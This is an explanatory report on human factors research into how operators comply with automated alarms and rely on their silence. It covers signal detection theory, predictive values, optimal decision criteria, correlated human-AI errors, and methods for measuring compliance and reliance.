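# Compliance and reliance: how people respond to automated alarms and to their silence

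## What an alarm tells an operator, and the two ways of responding

People respond to an automated alarm in two ways, called compliance and reliance. Compliance is the tendency to act as if an event is present because the alarm has sounded. Reliance is the tendency to refrain from acting, or from checking, because the alarm is silent. The terms come from human factors research, which combines psychology and engineering to study how people work with machines. They apply to any device that monitors for one kind of event and gives a yes-or-no output. According to Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, such devices are the most widely used decision aids and are found in flight decks, industrial control rooms, vehicles, medical equipment and smart homes.

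Here, *aid* means the device, and *operator* means the person who receives its output and makes the final decision. An *alert* is the aid's message that the event is present. *Silence* is either the absence of an alert or an explicit all-clear, such as a green light.

### A warning for ice in the carburettor

The carburettor of a small aeroplane cools as it mixes fuel with air. Cavage, Newcomb and Biehl reported in *Light Aircraft Piston Engine Carburetor Ice Detector/Warning Device Sensitivity/Effectiveness* (1982) that evaporating fuel and expanding air can together lower the temperature by nearly 70 °F (39 °C). Ice can therefore form inside the carburettor even on a warm day, restricting the flow of fuel and air, and the engine may stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board, in *Engine Power Loss Due to Carburetor Icing* (2013), counted about 250 accidents between 2000 and 2011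 in which carburettor icing was a cause or a factor.

The first sign of carburettor ice is usually a small drop in engine speed or manifold pressure, both of which the pilot can read from instruments. The pilot can then pull the carburettor heat lever, which sends hot air through the carburettor and melts the ice. Because hot air is less dense, this reduces engine power, by up to 15% according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association in *The Case of the Mysterious Lever*.

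*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) uses a simplified cockpit warning for carburettor ice as an example. Suppose the warning is a light. When it comes on, the pilot can immediately pull a lever that clears ice, check the engine instruments first, or carry on as before. If there is no ice, pulling the lever reduces power for no benefit, which matters in a climb.

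The pilot also has a decision to make while the light is off, which is most of the flight. The pilot can stop checking the engine instruments and look out for other aircraft, or keep checking them every minute or so, as if there were no light. Not checking them frees attention for the rest of the flying, but if ice forms and the light stays off, the pilot may notice nothing until the engine runs rough.

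Pilots had some reason to doubt both the alerts and the silence of real ice detectors. Cavage and colleagues tested two commercial devices for the US Federal Aviation Administration, on an engine fitted with cameras that showed the inside of the carburettor. One device shone a beam of light at a sensor and switched on a cockpit lamp when frost blocked the beam. At higher engine speeds it detected frost so early that the testers thought some pilots might not believe it. Such an alert is correct but looks false, because a pilot who checks the instruments finds nothing wrong yet.

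The unlit lamp could also mislead. Partway through the tests the device stopped detecting ice under any condition, and the team traced the fault to a power supply delivering 14.5 volts. They reset the device at 12 volts and it worked again. In further trials, a voltage well above the one at which they had adjusted the device kept the lamp off even over heavy ice, while a voltage below it kept the lamp on all the time. The testers could see the ice through cameras, but a pilot would have had only an unlit lamp, which looks the same whether the carburettor is clear or the detector has failed.

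### What the two responses look like

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) defines compliance as the tendency to perform an action that the alert cues, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action as long as no alert comes. When operators have several tasks at once, both responses show largely in where they direct their attention. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes a compliant operator as one who quickly leaves other tasks and turns to the monitored system once the alert sounds. A reliant operator assumes that the alert will sound whenever something goes wrong, so sees no need to examine the raw data (the gauges or images that directly show the system's state) and gives full attention to other work.

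Wickens and his co-authors recorded the eye movements of student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and monitored gauges for system failures. Pilots without an aid spent 13% of their viewing time on the gauges. Those with an auditory alert that never erred spent 5.7%, and the difference directly shows their reliance on it. Compliance showed in how quickly pilots first looked at the gauges. When a failure occurred while they were examining a target, unaided pilots took 19 seconds on average to look, whereas those with the perfect alert looked 4.5 seconds after it sounded. Looking is only the first step, because a pilot may see nothing unusual and decide that the alert was false.

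An operator can show one response without the other. A pilot who pulls the lever at every alert but never stops checking the instruments is compliant but hardly reliant. The reverse makes sense when a warning light comes on at the slightest trace of frost. The pilot may ignore the light when it is on and still take an unlit light as good evidence that the carburettor is clear.

People can take either response too far. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) defines over-compliance as accepting every alert or recommendation without confirming it, and over-reliance as taking the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well and failing to monitor for a long time. Drnec and her colleagues prefer these terms because they describe observable behaviour without implying a particular state of mind. Trust, which much of the older research tried to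 measure, predicts behaviour poorly. The paper cites operators who reported high trust in an automated system but then chose manual control, and others who reported low trust but still used a poor system, particularly under heavy workload.

### Signal detection theory

Most of the research on alarms uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account from the 1940s of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. For example, a factory inspector may have to identify defective items that are longer on average than intact ones, even though some intact items are longer than some defective ones. Douer and Meyer gave this task to 60 students, who saw rectangles on a screen and had to accept or reject each one. To help the students, a small square turned red for "defective" and green for "intact".

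In the theory, defective items are the *signal* and intact items are the *noise*. Plotting how often each length occurs in each group gives two overlapping bell-shaped curves, with the signal curve to the right. A detector, whether a person or a machine, classifies every item longer than a threshold length as defective and every other item as intact. A defective item above the threshold is a *hit*, and one below it is a *miss*. An intact item above the threshold is a *false alarm*, and one below it is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate is the share of defective items above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of intact items above it.

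Because the curves overlap, no threshold removes both kinds of error. Moving it to the left catches more defects and also condemns more good items. Moving it to the right does the opposite. The only way to reduce both errors together is to pull the curves apart, for example with a better measuring instrument. The theory therefore describes a detector with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

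d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 69% gives about 0.5, 84% gives about 1, and 31% gives about −0.5.

The weaker of the two aids in Douer and Meyer's first experiment had a hit rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 31%. Its d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and its c is −½ (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so it had no bias toward or against giving an alert. If an engineer moved its threshold half a standard deviation to the left, the hit rate would rise to 84% and the false alarm rate to 50%. Its d′ would still be 1 − 0 = 1, but its c would fall to −½ (1 + 0) = −0.5. The aid would give alerts more often but would be no better at telling defective items from intact ones. The stronger aid had a hit rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 13%, which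 gives a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of 0.

Many papers instead express the criterion as a likelihood ratio, β, which is the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at the threshold. This ratio is how many times likelier an observation at the threshold is under signal than under noise. When the two curves are normal and equally wide, the natural logarithm of β equals c × d′, as Meyer and Kuchar (2020) note in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. A c of 0 corresponds to a β of 1, and the shifted threshold above to a β of about 0.6. Real evidence may not follow such curves. Meyer and Kuchar explain that d′ then describes the detector as if it faced the simple problem with normal curves, which is still useful for comparing designs.

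*Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) lists among the advantages of signal detection theory that it separates accuracy from bias and that the same measures apply to a human, a machine or the two together. The ice detector shows why separating accuracy from bias matters. The manufacturer called the detector's knob a sensitivity control, but turning it changed the criterion and left d′ alone. The hit and false alarm rates were both 100% when the lamp was always on and both 0% when it was always off. The probe's position did affect d′, because at low engine speeds the airflow in the carburettor made the probe a poor detector of ice. Turning up the knob could have caught some of the missed ice, but only at the risk of more false alarms.

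### Base rate and predictive values

Hit rates and false alarm rates start from the truth: of all the defective items, how many got a red light? An operator is in the opposite position, with a red light in view and the truth unknown. What the operator needs is the probability that this item is defective, and that depends partly on how common defects are. The *base rate* is the proportion of all cases in which the event is present. In Douer and Meyer's factory it was 40%. For 1,000 items and the weaker aid, the expected counts are these:

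| | Defective (signal) | Intact (noise) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light (alert) | 276 hits | 186 false alarms | 462 |
| Green light (silence) | 124 misses | 414 correct rejections | 538 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the probability that the event is present, given an alert. In the top row, 276 of the 462 red lights are correct, so the PPV is 60%. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the probability that the event is absent, given silence. In the second row, 414 of the 538 green lights are correct, so the NPV is 77%. An inspector who knew only the base rate would give any item a 40% chance of being defective. A red light raises that to 60%, and a green light lowers it to 23%. An inspector who always followed the aid would reject 186 good items and let 124 defective ones through.

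Moving the threshold changes the two values in opposite directions. When the same aid is set to alert more readily (84% hits, 50% false alarms), the PPV falls to 53% and the NPV rises to 82%, so its alerts are right less often and its green lights more often. Greater sensitivity raises both values, to a PPV of 82% and an NPV of 91% for the stronger aid. The PPV also falls with the base rate of the event, even if the aid is unchanged.

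According to Wiczorek and her co-authors, Meyer's 2004 analysis implies that compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. This describes how a rational operator would behave, and people may behave differently.

### Where the distinction came from

The operator is also a detector. A pilot who watches for a drop in engine speed has noisy evidence, because engine speed can fall for reasons other than ice, and must set some threshold for pulling the lever. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) therefore modelled the person and the alarm as two detectors in series, whose sources of information are noisy and partly correlated. The model was meant for automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automated monitor makes a first decision and a person, once alerted, examines the data and confirms or overrules it. An awkward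 consequence for designers is that the threshold that is best for the alarm alone is not the best one for the pair.

In such a series, the person makes the final decision and can weigh the aid's output against their own evidence. A sensible operator requires less evidence of a problem after an alert and more after silence, but people may not make these two adjustments equally well.

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) proposed that compliance and reliance reflect two dimensions of trust. Students in his experiment judged a visual stimulus in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator. He varied how valid the warnings were and how close the indicator was to the stimulus. The students only partly adjusted to the warnings' validity, and they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment, particularly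 when the display combined the warning with the stimulus. Meyer cautiously described his conclusion as a "possible distinction" between compliance and reliance. Meyer (2004) developed this distinction into a general framework in which responses depend on what would be rational, on the task and on the operator.

### Two meanings of "reliance"

Outside this line of work, "reliance" usually has a broader meaning. Much research on people and AI uses it for accepting any advice from a system, whether that is "there is a tumour", "there is no tumour" or "the answer is B". *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes "over-reliance on automation" as a general source of bad decisions. Even Douer and Meyer, who define reliance narrowly, later write that participants "relied less" on the weaker aid when referring to both its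 red and its green lights.

The broad sense of *reliance* can hide differences between operators. Suppose one inspector goes along with every red light and half of the green ones for the 1,000 items in the table. She agrees with the aid on about 73% of items. A second inspector goes along with every green light but only 42% of the red ones, and he also agrees on about 73%. A study that recorded only the rate of agreement would find them equally "reliant", although she distrusts the all-clear, he distrusts the alerts, and they would need different remedies. This report therefore uses *reliance* only in the narrow sense of a response to silence, and *advice-following* for how often people accept an AI's suggestion of any kind.

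## How an ideal operator would use alerts and silence

Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985) has two criteria, the amounts of evidence an operator should require after an alert and after silence. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe it as the most common account of how people work with yes-or-no aids. The model assumes an ideal operator who knows the base rate, the aid's error rates and how serious each mistake is, and who combines them perfectly. Real operators move their criteria in the right direction, but not far enough.

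### The best criterion without an aid

In Douer and Meyer's simulated factory, students gained one point for every correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Misjudging an intact item therefore left a student two points worse off than judging it correctly, and misjudging a defective item left them three points worse off.

An inspector without an aid sees only the item's length. Suppose that this length is L times as likely among defective items as among intact ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the item is defective are then L × p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. Rejecting the item is the better bet when these odds exceed 2/3, which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If U stands for that cost ratio, the inspector should reject whenever L is greater than

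β* = U × (1 − p)/p

In this factory β* is (2/3) × (0.6/0.4) = 1. Intact items are more common, which raises the criterion, but accepting a defective item is the worse mistake, which lowers it. These effects cancel, so the best threshold lies midway between the two curves.

### Two criteria instead of one

A red or green light changes the odds before the inspector has looked at the item. The probability of a defect is no longer the base rate. It is the PPV after a red light and 1 − NPV after a green one, so the formula becomes:

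After an alert: β = U × (1 − PPV)/PPV

After silence: β = U × NPV/(1 − NPV)

With the weaker of Douer and Meyer's aids, the red light marks 276 defective items for every 186 intact ones, so β is (2/3) × (186/276) = 0.45. The inspector should reject a red-lit item even if its length is twice as typical of intact items as of defective ones. The green light marks 414 intact items for every 124 defective ones, so β is (2/3) × (414/124) = 2.2. She should accept a green-lit item even if its length is twice as typical of defective items as of intact ones.

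Let h be the aid's hit rate and f its false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem turns the two formulas into:

After an alert: β = β* × f/h

After silence: β = β* × (1 − f)/(1 − h)

An alert therefore lowers ln β by ln(h/f), and silence raises it by ln[(1 − f)/(1 − h)]. Adding the two shifts gives the distance between the criteria:

Gap in ln β = ln(h/f) + ln[(1 − f)/(1 − h)]

The base rate and the costs appear only in β*, so they do not affect the gap. If the factory raised the penalty for accepting a defective item, the inspector should lower both criteria by the same amount. The gap is zero for an aid that is as likely to alert to noise as to signals, and it grows without limit as the aid approaches perfect accuracy.

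The operator's own ability does not affect the gap in ln β either, but it does affect the distance between the two thresholds on the evidence scale. Since ln β equals c × d′, that distance is the gap divided by the operator's d′. For Douer and Meyer's weaker aid, the optimal distance is 1.6 standard deviations for an inspector with a d′ of 1 and 0.7 for one with a d′ of 2.3. The better inspector needs a smaller shift because the same change in length changes the odds more.

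### A worked example

Meyer and Kuchar illustrate the model with an operator and an aid that both have a d′ of 1. Signal and noise are equally common, and a false alarm by the operator is half as bad as a miss. The aid's c is −0.3, so it is biased toward giving alerts. The operator's c and ln β are equal because the operator's d′ is 1.

Without the aid, β* is 0.5 × (0.5/0.5) = 0.5, and the operator's best c is ln 0.5 = −0.693. The aid's settings give it a hit rate of 79% and a false alarm rate of 42%. An alert lowers the operator's c by 0.63, to −1.321, and silence raises it by 1.01, to 0.313. Silence has the larger effect because when an aid alerts readily, like the carburettor light that comes on at the slightest trace of frost, its silence is more informative than its alerts.

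The remaining step is to find how well the two perform together. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to an experiment on diagnostic aids called *Leaving money on the table* (2025), sets out the calculation. An operator with criterion c has a hit rate of Φ(d′/2 − c) and a false alarm rate of Φ(−d′/2 − c). The function Φ reverses z, turning a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. The joint hit rate is a mixture of the signals that the aid caught and those it missed:

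Joint hit rate = h × (operator's hit rate after an alert) + (1 − h) × (operator's hit rate after silence)

The joint false alarm rate has the same form, with f in place of h and the operator's false alarm rates in place of the hit rates. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the operator acts on 96.6% of signals and 79.4% of noise after an alert, and on 57.4% of signals and 20.8% of noise after silence. The joint hit rate is 0.788 × 0.966 + 0.212 × 0.574 = 0.883, and the joint false alarm rate is 0.421 × 0.794 + 0.579 × 0.208 = 0.455. The *effective sensitivity* of operator and aid together, d′eff, is calculated from these rates in the usual way, as z(0.883) − z(0.455), or about 1.3.

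The table below shows the expected errors for 1,000 cases, half of them signals. In the cost column, each false alarm counts as one and each miss as two.

| | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 58 | 288 | 404 |
| Aid alone | 106 | 210 | 422 |
| Operator with aid, ideal criteria | 59 | 227 | 345 |

With the aid, the operator has 61 fewer false alarms and almost the same number of misses, and the total cost falls by about 15%. An operator who always followed the aid would do worse than one without it, because the aid's threshold does not suit these costs.

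### Why compliance should follow the PPV and reliance the NPV

Meyer based his 2004 analysis on the expected value of each response. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, write the argument out for an operator who has no information except the aid's output. After an alert, acting is the better choice if

PPV × V(hit) + (1 − PPV) × V(false alarm) > PPV × V(miss) + (1 − PPV) × V(correct rejection)

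where V is the value of each outcome to the operator. With the cost ratio U from before, this simplifies to PPV > U/(1 + U). An inspector in Douer and Meyer's factory who could not see the items should reject the red-lit ones if more than 40% of them are defective. The NPV does not enter, because every term concerns cases in which the aid has given an alert. The comparison after silence likewise contains only the NPV: the inspector should accept green-lit items if more than 60% of them are intact.

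The same separation holds for an operator who also has evidence of their own. If the costs and the operator's own sensitivity stay the same, β depends only on the PPV after an alert and only on the NPV after silence.

A pilot can use a similar calculation to decide whether to glance at the engine instruments when the warning light is off. While the light is off, the probability that ice has formed is 1 − NPV. The glance is worthwhile if that probability, multiplied by the harm a glance would prevent if there were ice, exceeds the expected harm from looking away from other things.

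### False alarms and misses each change both values

Researchers often shorten this argument to the rule that false alarms hurt compliance and misses hurt reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues make a similar claim, that the PPV falls as false alarms increase, whereas the NPV depends on misses. The rule describes the larger effect of each type of error but omits a smaller one. Each additional miss also means one fewer correct alert, which lowers the PPV.

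The table compares three aids at a base rate of 50%. The last two columns show how far each output should move an ideal operator's ln β.

| Aid's hit rate | Aid's false alarm rate | PPV | NPV | Shift after an alert | Shift after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | −2.20 | +2.20 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.69 | −1.79 | +0.81 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.86 | −0.81 | +1.79 |

In 1,000 cases, the first aid gives 450 correct alerts and 50 false alarms. The second aid also gives 50 false alarms but only 300 correct alerts, so its PPV is 300/350 instead of 450/500. Its NPV drops much further, because misses rise from 50 to 200. An ideal operator who moved from the first aid to the second would shift 63% less after silence and 18% less after an alert. The third aid has extra false alarms instead of extra misses, so it would reduce the operator's shift more after an alert than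 after silence.

The amounts in the last two columns do not depend on the base rate. When the hit rate falls from 90% to 60%, the odds of a signal after an alert fall by a third and the odds of a signal after silence quadruple.

Some crossover is therefore rational, and slightly weaker compliance with an aid that misses more signals does not show that operators are making an error. The rule is exact only for aids that make one kind of mistake. An aid that never gives a false alarm has a PPV of 100% however many signals it misses, and an aid that never misses has an NPV of 100% however often it gives a false alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that some earlier experiments used such extreme values. If false alarms weaken reliance on an aid that never misses, the predictive values cannot explain it.

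To test compliance and reliance separately with an aid that produces both misses and false alarms, an experimenter must hold one predictive value constant while changing the other. Wiczorek and her colleagues compared aids with NPVs of 75% and 95%, both with a PPV of 90%. Moving the threshold would have changed both values, so the two aids also differed in d′ (1.93 and 3.03). At the study's base rate of 50%, these predictive values imply hit rates of about 69% and 95%, and false alarm rates of about 8% and 11%. The aid with fewer misses had to give more false alarms, or its PPV would have risen too. It was also much better overall, so comparing the two aids cannot hold general quality constant.

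### The ceiling on joint performance

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the highest d′eff that an operator and an aid can reach. For each pair of sensitivities they varied the aid's criterion, worked out the operator's two best criteria each time and kept the best result. A simple formula approximates the results, explaining 99.7% of their variance:

d′eff ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A)

Here d′H is the sensitivity of the human operator and d′A is that of the aid. Without the last term, the formula gives the best possible performance with an aid that reports the full strength of its evidence. The last term reflects the operator's loss when the aid reduces that evidence to yes or no.

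| Operator's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best d′eff with a yes-or-no aid | Best d′eff if the aid shares its full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.24 |

The gain from combining the operator's judgment with the aid's is greatest when the two are equally good, and even then it is modest. At a base rate of 50%, an unbiased detector with a d′ of 1 is right in 69% of cases, and one with a d′ of 1.3 in 74%. When the aid's d′ is 2 and the operator's is 1, a perfectly rational operator raises accuracy from about 84% to 85%. Adding a person to such a system as a safeguard therefore improves detection very little.

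The formula is less dependable when the two detectors are very unequal. If one detector's d′ is below 0.3 times the other's, the formula gives a d′eff lower than the better detector's own d′. That cannot be the true maximum, because an ideal operator could always match the better detector by ignoring a poor aid or obeying a superb one.

### The cost of giving an aid the wrong weight

The distance between an operator's two criteria shows how much weight the operator gives the aid. Meyer and Kuchar divided the actual gap in ln β by the optimal gap. At a ratio of 0 the operator ignores the aid, at 1 the weight is ideal, and at very high ratios the operator's decisions simply repeat the aid's output. Applying the contingent criterion formulas to an operator with a d′ of 1, an unbiased aid, equal costs and a base rate of 50% gives these values of d′eff:

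| Aid's d′ | Aid ignored | Half the ideal weight | Ideal weight | Three times the ideal weight | Aid always obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a weak aid, the danger is overweighting. The operator can gain at most 0.08 from the aid, but can lose half of their own sensitivity by giving it too much weight. Underweighting does almost no harm, since the operator is nearly as good without the aid.

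With a strong aid, the danger is underweighting it, while overweighting it is nearly harmless. An operator who moves the criteria only half as far as they should reaches 1.86, which is worse than the aid would do alone. Mistakes in either direction do little harm only for the equally matched pair, so Meyer and Kuchar warn designers to take most care over operators' trust when the two sensitivities are far apart.

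### What the model assumes

Meyer and Kuchar list six simplifying assumptions behind these results. Two concern payoffs: the operator's are the same as the organisation's, and they depend on the outcome but not on the aid's output. The second can easily fail in real workplaces. A technician who overlooks a fault after dismissing an alert has to justify that decision, but may escape criticism for overlooking the same fault after silence. This gives the technician a personal reason to comply with alerts more than the PPV warrants.

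The model also assumes that decisions have two categories, that the signal and noise curves are normal and equally wide, and that an alert does not change these curves. Meyer and Kuchar mention data from Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) suggesting that people may discriminate differently after an alert, perhaps because they look more carefully. If an alert does sharpen the operator's own judgement, operator and aid together could exceed the calculated maximum performance. The model treats events as independent over time, whereas ice in a carburettor persists, so the pilot has several chances to notice it.

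The ceiling measures only detection. Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that an aid with a low d′ may still be worth having if it saves effort or helps operators keep track of a situation. They also acknowledge that an aid may improve detection but add too much work.

### When operator and aid share evidence

The model's most consequential assumption is that the operator and the aid make independent errors. They can still agree often because both are right, but among cases of the same kind, the aid must be no more likely to err when the operator's evidence is misleading. This is fairly close to true for a pilot who watches engine speed and a detector that shines a beam across the carburettor, since different things mislead them. The assumption fits poorly when an inspector and a camera both judge an item by its length, since the same items can mislead both.

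Shared errors reduce the best performance an operator and aid can achieve together. If each has a d′ of 1 and they pool all their evidence, the best joint d′ is 1.41 when their errors are uncorrelated, 1.15 when the correlation is 0.5, and 1 when the correlation is 1. Meyer and Kuchar therefore think their own figures are probably too high for real systems.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people who performed a tracking task while monitoring a system alongside an automated alarm. The person and the alarm received independent, partly independent or fully dependent information. Joint sensitivity fell as the information became more dependent, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which they thought were closer to real life.

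An ideal operator would know about the overlap and give the aid less weight. An operator who did not know would count the same evidence twice. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, suppose the operator sees exactly the evidence that the aid used but still applies the criteria for an independent aid. The aid alerts whenever the evidence is above −0.3. This is always above the operator's criterion after an alert, −1.321, so the operator always acts. After silence, the evidence is below −0.3 and therefore below the operator's criterion of 0.313, so the operator never acts. The operator's decisions always match the aid's, and the cost is 422 per 1,000 cases, compared with 404 without the aid.

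*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, for AI recommendations in general. It divides an AI's effect into the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows and a penalty for using that information badly. For a rational person the penalty is zero, so more information never hurts. For someone who neglects correlation, the effect depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one helps. When overlap is high, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone. This result is theoretical and assumes that people treat their own information and the AI's as fully independent.

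*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures how far a real human-AI pair departs from independence by the covariance of their errors, which is the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected by chance. If a person errs on 20% of cases and an AI on 10%, they would err together on 2% if their errors were independent. If they actually err together on 6%, the covariance is four percentage points. For an alarm, one should calculate the covariance separately for signal and noise, because two detectors that both miss often and rarely give false alarms will show an excess of shared errors across all cases even if their errors are independent within signal cases and within noise cases.

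It is hard to make the errors of current AI models independent of people's errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between their errors under which a person and a model together outperform either alone, and reports that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on several forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models err on different cases from people had limited success.

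## Measuring compliance and reliance

Researchers cannot observe an operator's criteria directly, so they infer them from behaviour. They can count decisions, time responses, track where the operator looks, or measure how well the operator does another task while the aid is silent. All of these measures are also affected by other factors, such as skill and workload. A skilled operator finds many signals without help, and a busy one may respond slowly to an alert she believes. The most informative measures therefore compare operators' behaviour with and without the aid.

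### Counting alerts and silences

The simplest measure of compliance is the share of alerts that operators act on. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality suggests using it to evaluate how well clinicians accept an alert or reminder over time. The agency's guide cites work at the Indiana University School of Medicine, where physicians entered follow-up orders 46.3% of the time when a computer suggested them.

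That figure does not show how far the suggestions changed what physicians did, because they would have entered some of the orders anyway. An operator who would have found the signal unaided still counts as compliant. In a large randomised trial in primary care, *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback*, clinicians who saw reminders at the point of care carried out 27.5% of the recommended actions, compared with 22.8% in a control group that received monthly feedback. The reminders therefore added only 4.7 percentage points, and the monthly feedback may have prompted some of the control group's actions.

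In principle, the raw count can be high even for an operator who ignores the aid. Suppose half of all cases are signals and the aid has a d′ of 2 and no bias, which gives it a PPV and an NPV of 84%. An expert with a d′ of 3 who never looks at the aid would still act in 80% of the cases where it gives an alert and take no action in 80% of the cases where it is silent, because she and the aid are both usually right.

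The share of alerts she acts on would also change with the base rate. If only 10% of cases were signals, the PPV would fall to 37%, and the expert, using the same criterion, would act on 39% of alerts. A researcher who plotted these figures would see compliance fall with the PPV, as theory predicts, even though the expert had never looked at the aid.

Silences are also harder to count in continuous monitoring than in an inspection task, where every item gets a red or a green light and a researcher can count the green ones. A carburettor warning that stays off for a two-hour flight could count as one silence or as 7,200 one-second silences. Studies of continuous monitoring therefore tend to measure reliance through attention or performance on a second task.

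### Splitting agreement by whether the aid was right

Counting responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately is more informative. The expert acts on 93% of correct alerts and 7% of false alarms, whereas an operator who obeys every alert acts on 100% of both. These two rates are the operator's hit rate and false alarm rate after an alert. After silence, the hit rate is calculated from the signals the aid missed, and the false alarm rate from the noise it correctly passed over.

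Research on AI advice often asks people for a decision both before and after they see the advice, so that each case has its own baseline. Campagner and colleagues (2026) list several measures that compare the two decisions. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Two other ratios measure how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. All three measure advice-following, but a researcher could calculate them separately for alerts and silence.

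A rational operator can score below 100% on both ratios. With the aid described above and equal costs, an ideal operator with a d′ of 1 acts on 98% of correct alerts and 88% of false alarms. She cannot reject more false alarms without rejecting too many correct alerts. Someone who judged her only by the cases in which the aid was wrong would call her over-compliant.

The decision people make before they see the advice may also differ from the one they would make if no advice were coming. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues on people who searched an image before a computer marked suspicious areas. In that first search, they covered less of the image than when no marks would follow. They may have relied on the marks to catch what they missed.

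### Response times

Researchers often measure compliance by how long an operator takes after an alert to first look at the monitored system or act. They compare this with the time taken to notice the same event without an aid, as Wickens and his colleagues did in their drone experiment.

Response time shows how readily operators drop other work to respond to an alert, which a count of their decisions would miss. But a slow response can reflect distrust, a heavy workload or careful checking. Ignored alerts have no response time, which can distort the average. An operator who responds to half of the alerts after two seconds and ignores the rest has a lower average than one who responds to every alert after four seconds. Researchers therefore need to report the share of unanswered alerts along with the average time.

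People sometimes leave an alert unanswered because they missed or misunderstood it, not because they chose to ignore it. In *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022) argue that a response to a robot's cue counts as compliance only if the person perceived and understood the cue. By the same reasoning, a nurse who did not hear an alarm has not rejected it. Observers in the field cannot usually see whether someone noticed a cue, so Boos and colleagues suggest interviewing a sample of people to estimate how often cues are noticed.

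### Second tasks and eye movements

Reliance frees attention, which should improve performance on other tasks. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested this with 65 students in a simulated flight. The students kept a drifting cursor on target with a joystick, managed fuel tanks and watched four engine gauges for failures. A failure disappeared after ten seconds if they did not press the right key. One group had no aid, and the other four had a red alert that gave no false alarms but missed 6% to 31% of failures, depending on the group.

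Onnasch and colleagues measured how far the cursor strayed from its target and how far the fuel levels strayed from the ideal. The groups differed in how their tracking performance changed over the session, but not in how their fuel management changed. If the researchers had measured only fuel management, they might have concluded that the aids made no difference to the students' other work. Good performance on a second task is also only indirect evidence of reliance, because an operator can improve through practice or by trying harder.

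Eye movements show more directly where attention goes. The team recorded the share of viewing time that students spent on the gauges, and analysed periods with and without an alert separately. Looking at the gauges during silence indicates low reliance, but looking at them during an alert is part of the normal response, since the students had to find out which gauge had failed. An average over the whole session would mix the two. The separate analysis had no unaided baseline, however, because the group without an aid had no alert periods.

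Another sign of reliance is how many of the aid's misses the operator catches. Students working with the best aid detected 95.8% of failures jointly with it, while the unaided group detected 73.2%. But the aid alone caught 93.75%, so if the students dealt with every failure it announced, they found only about a third of those it missed. Joint performance was high, even though the students were probably monitoring less well than they would have without help. The estimate is rough because this aid missed only one failure in each ten-minute block.

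### Checks of the raw data

Besides following or rejecting an aid's output, many operators can check the raw data before they respond. Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) therefore counts "blind" compliance and reliance separately from cross-checking. Counting blind responses avoids part of the baseline problem, because an operator who has not looked at the raw data cannot have found the signal herself.

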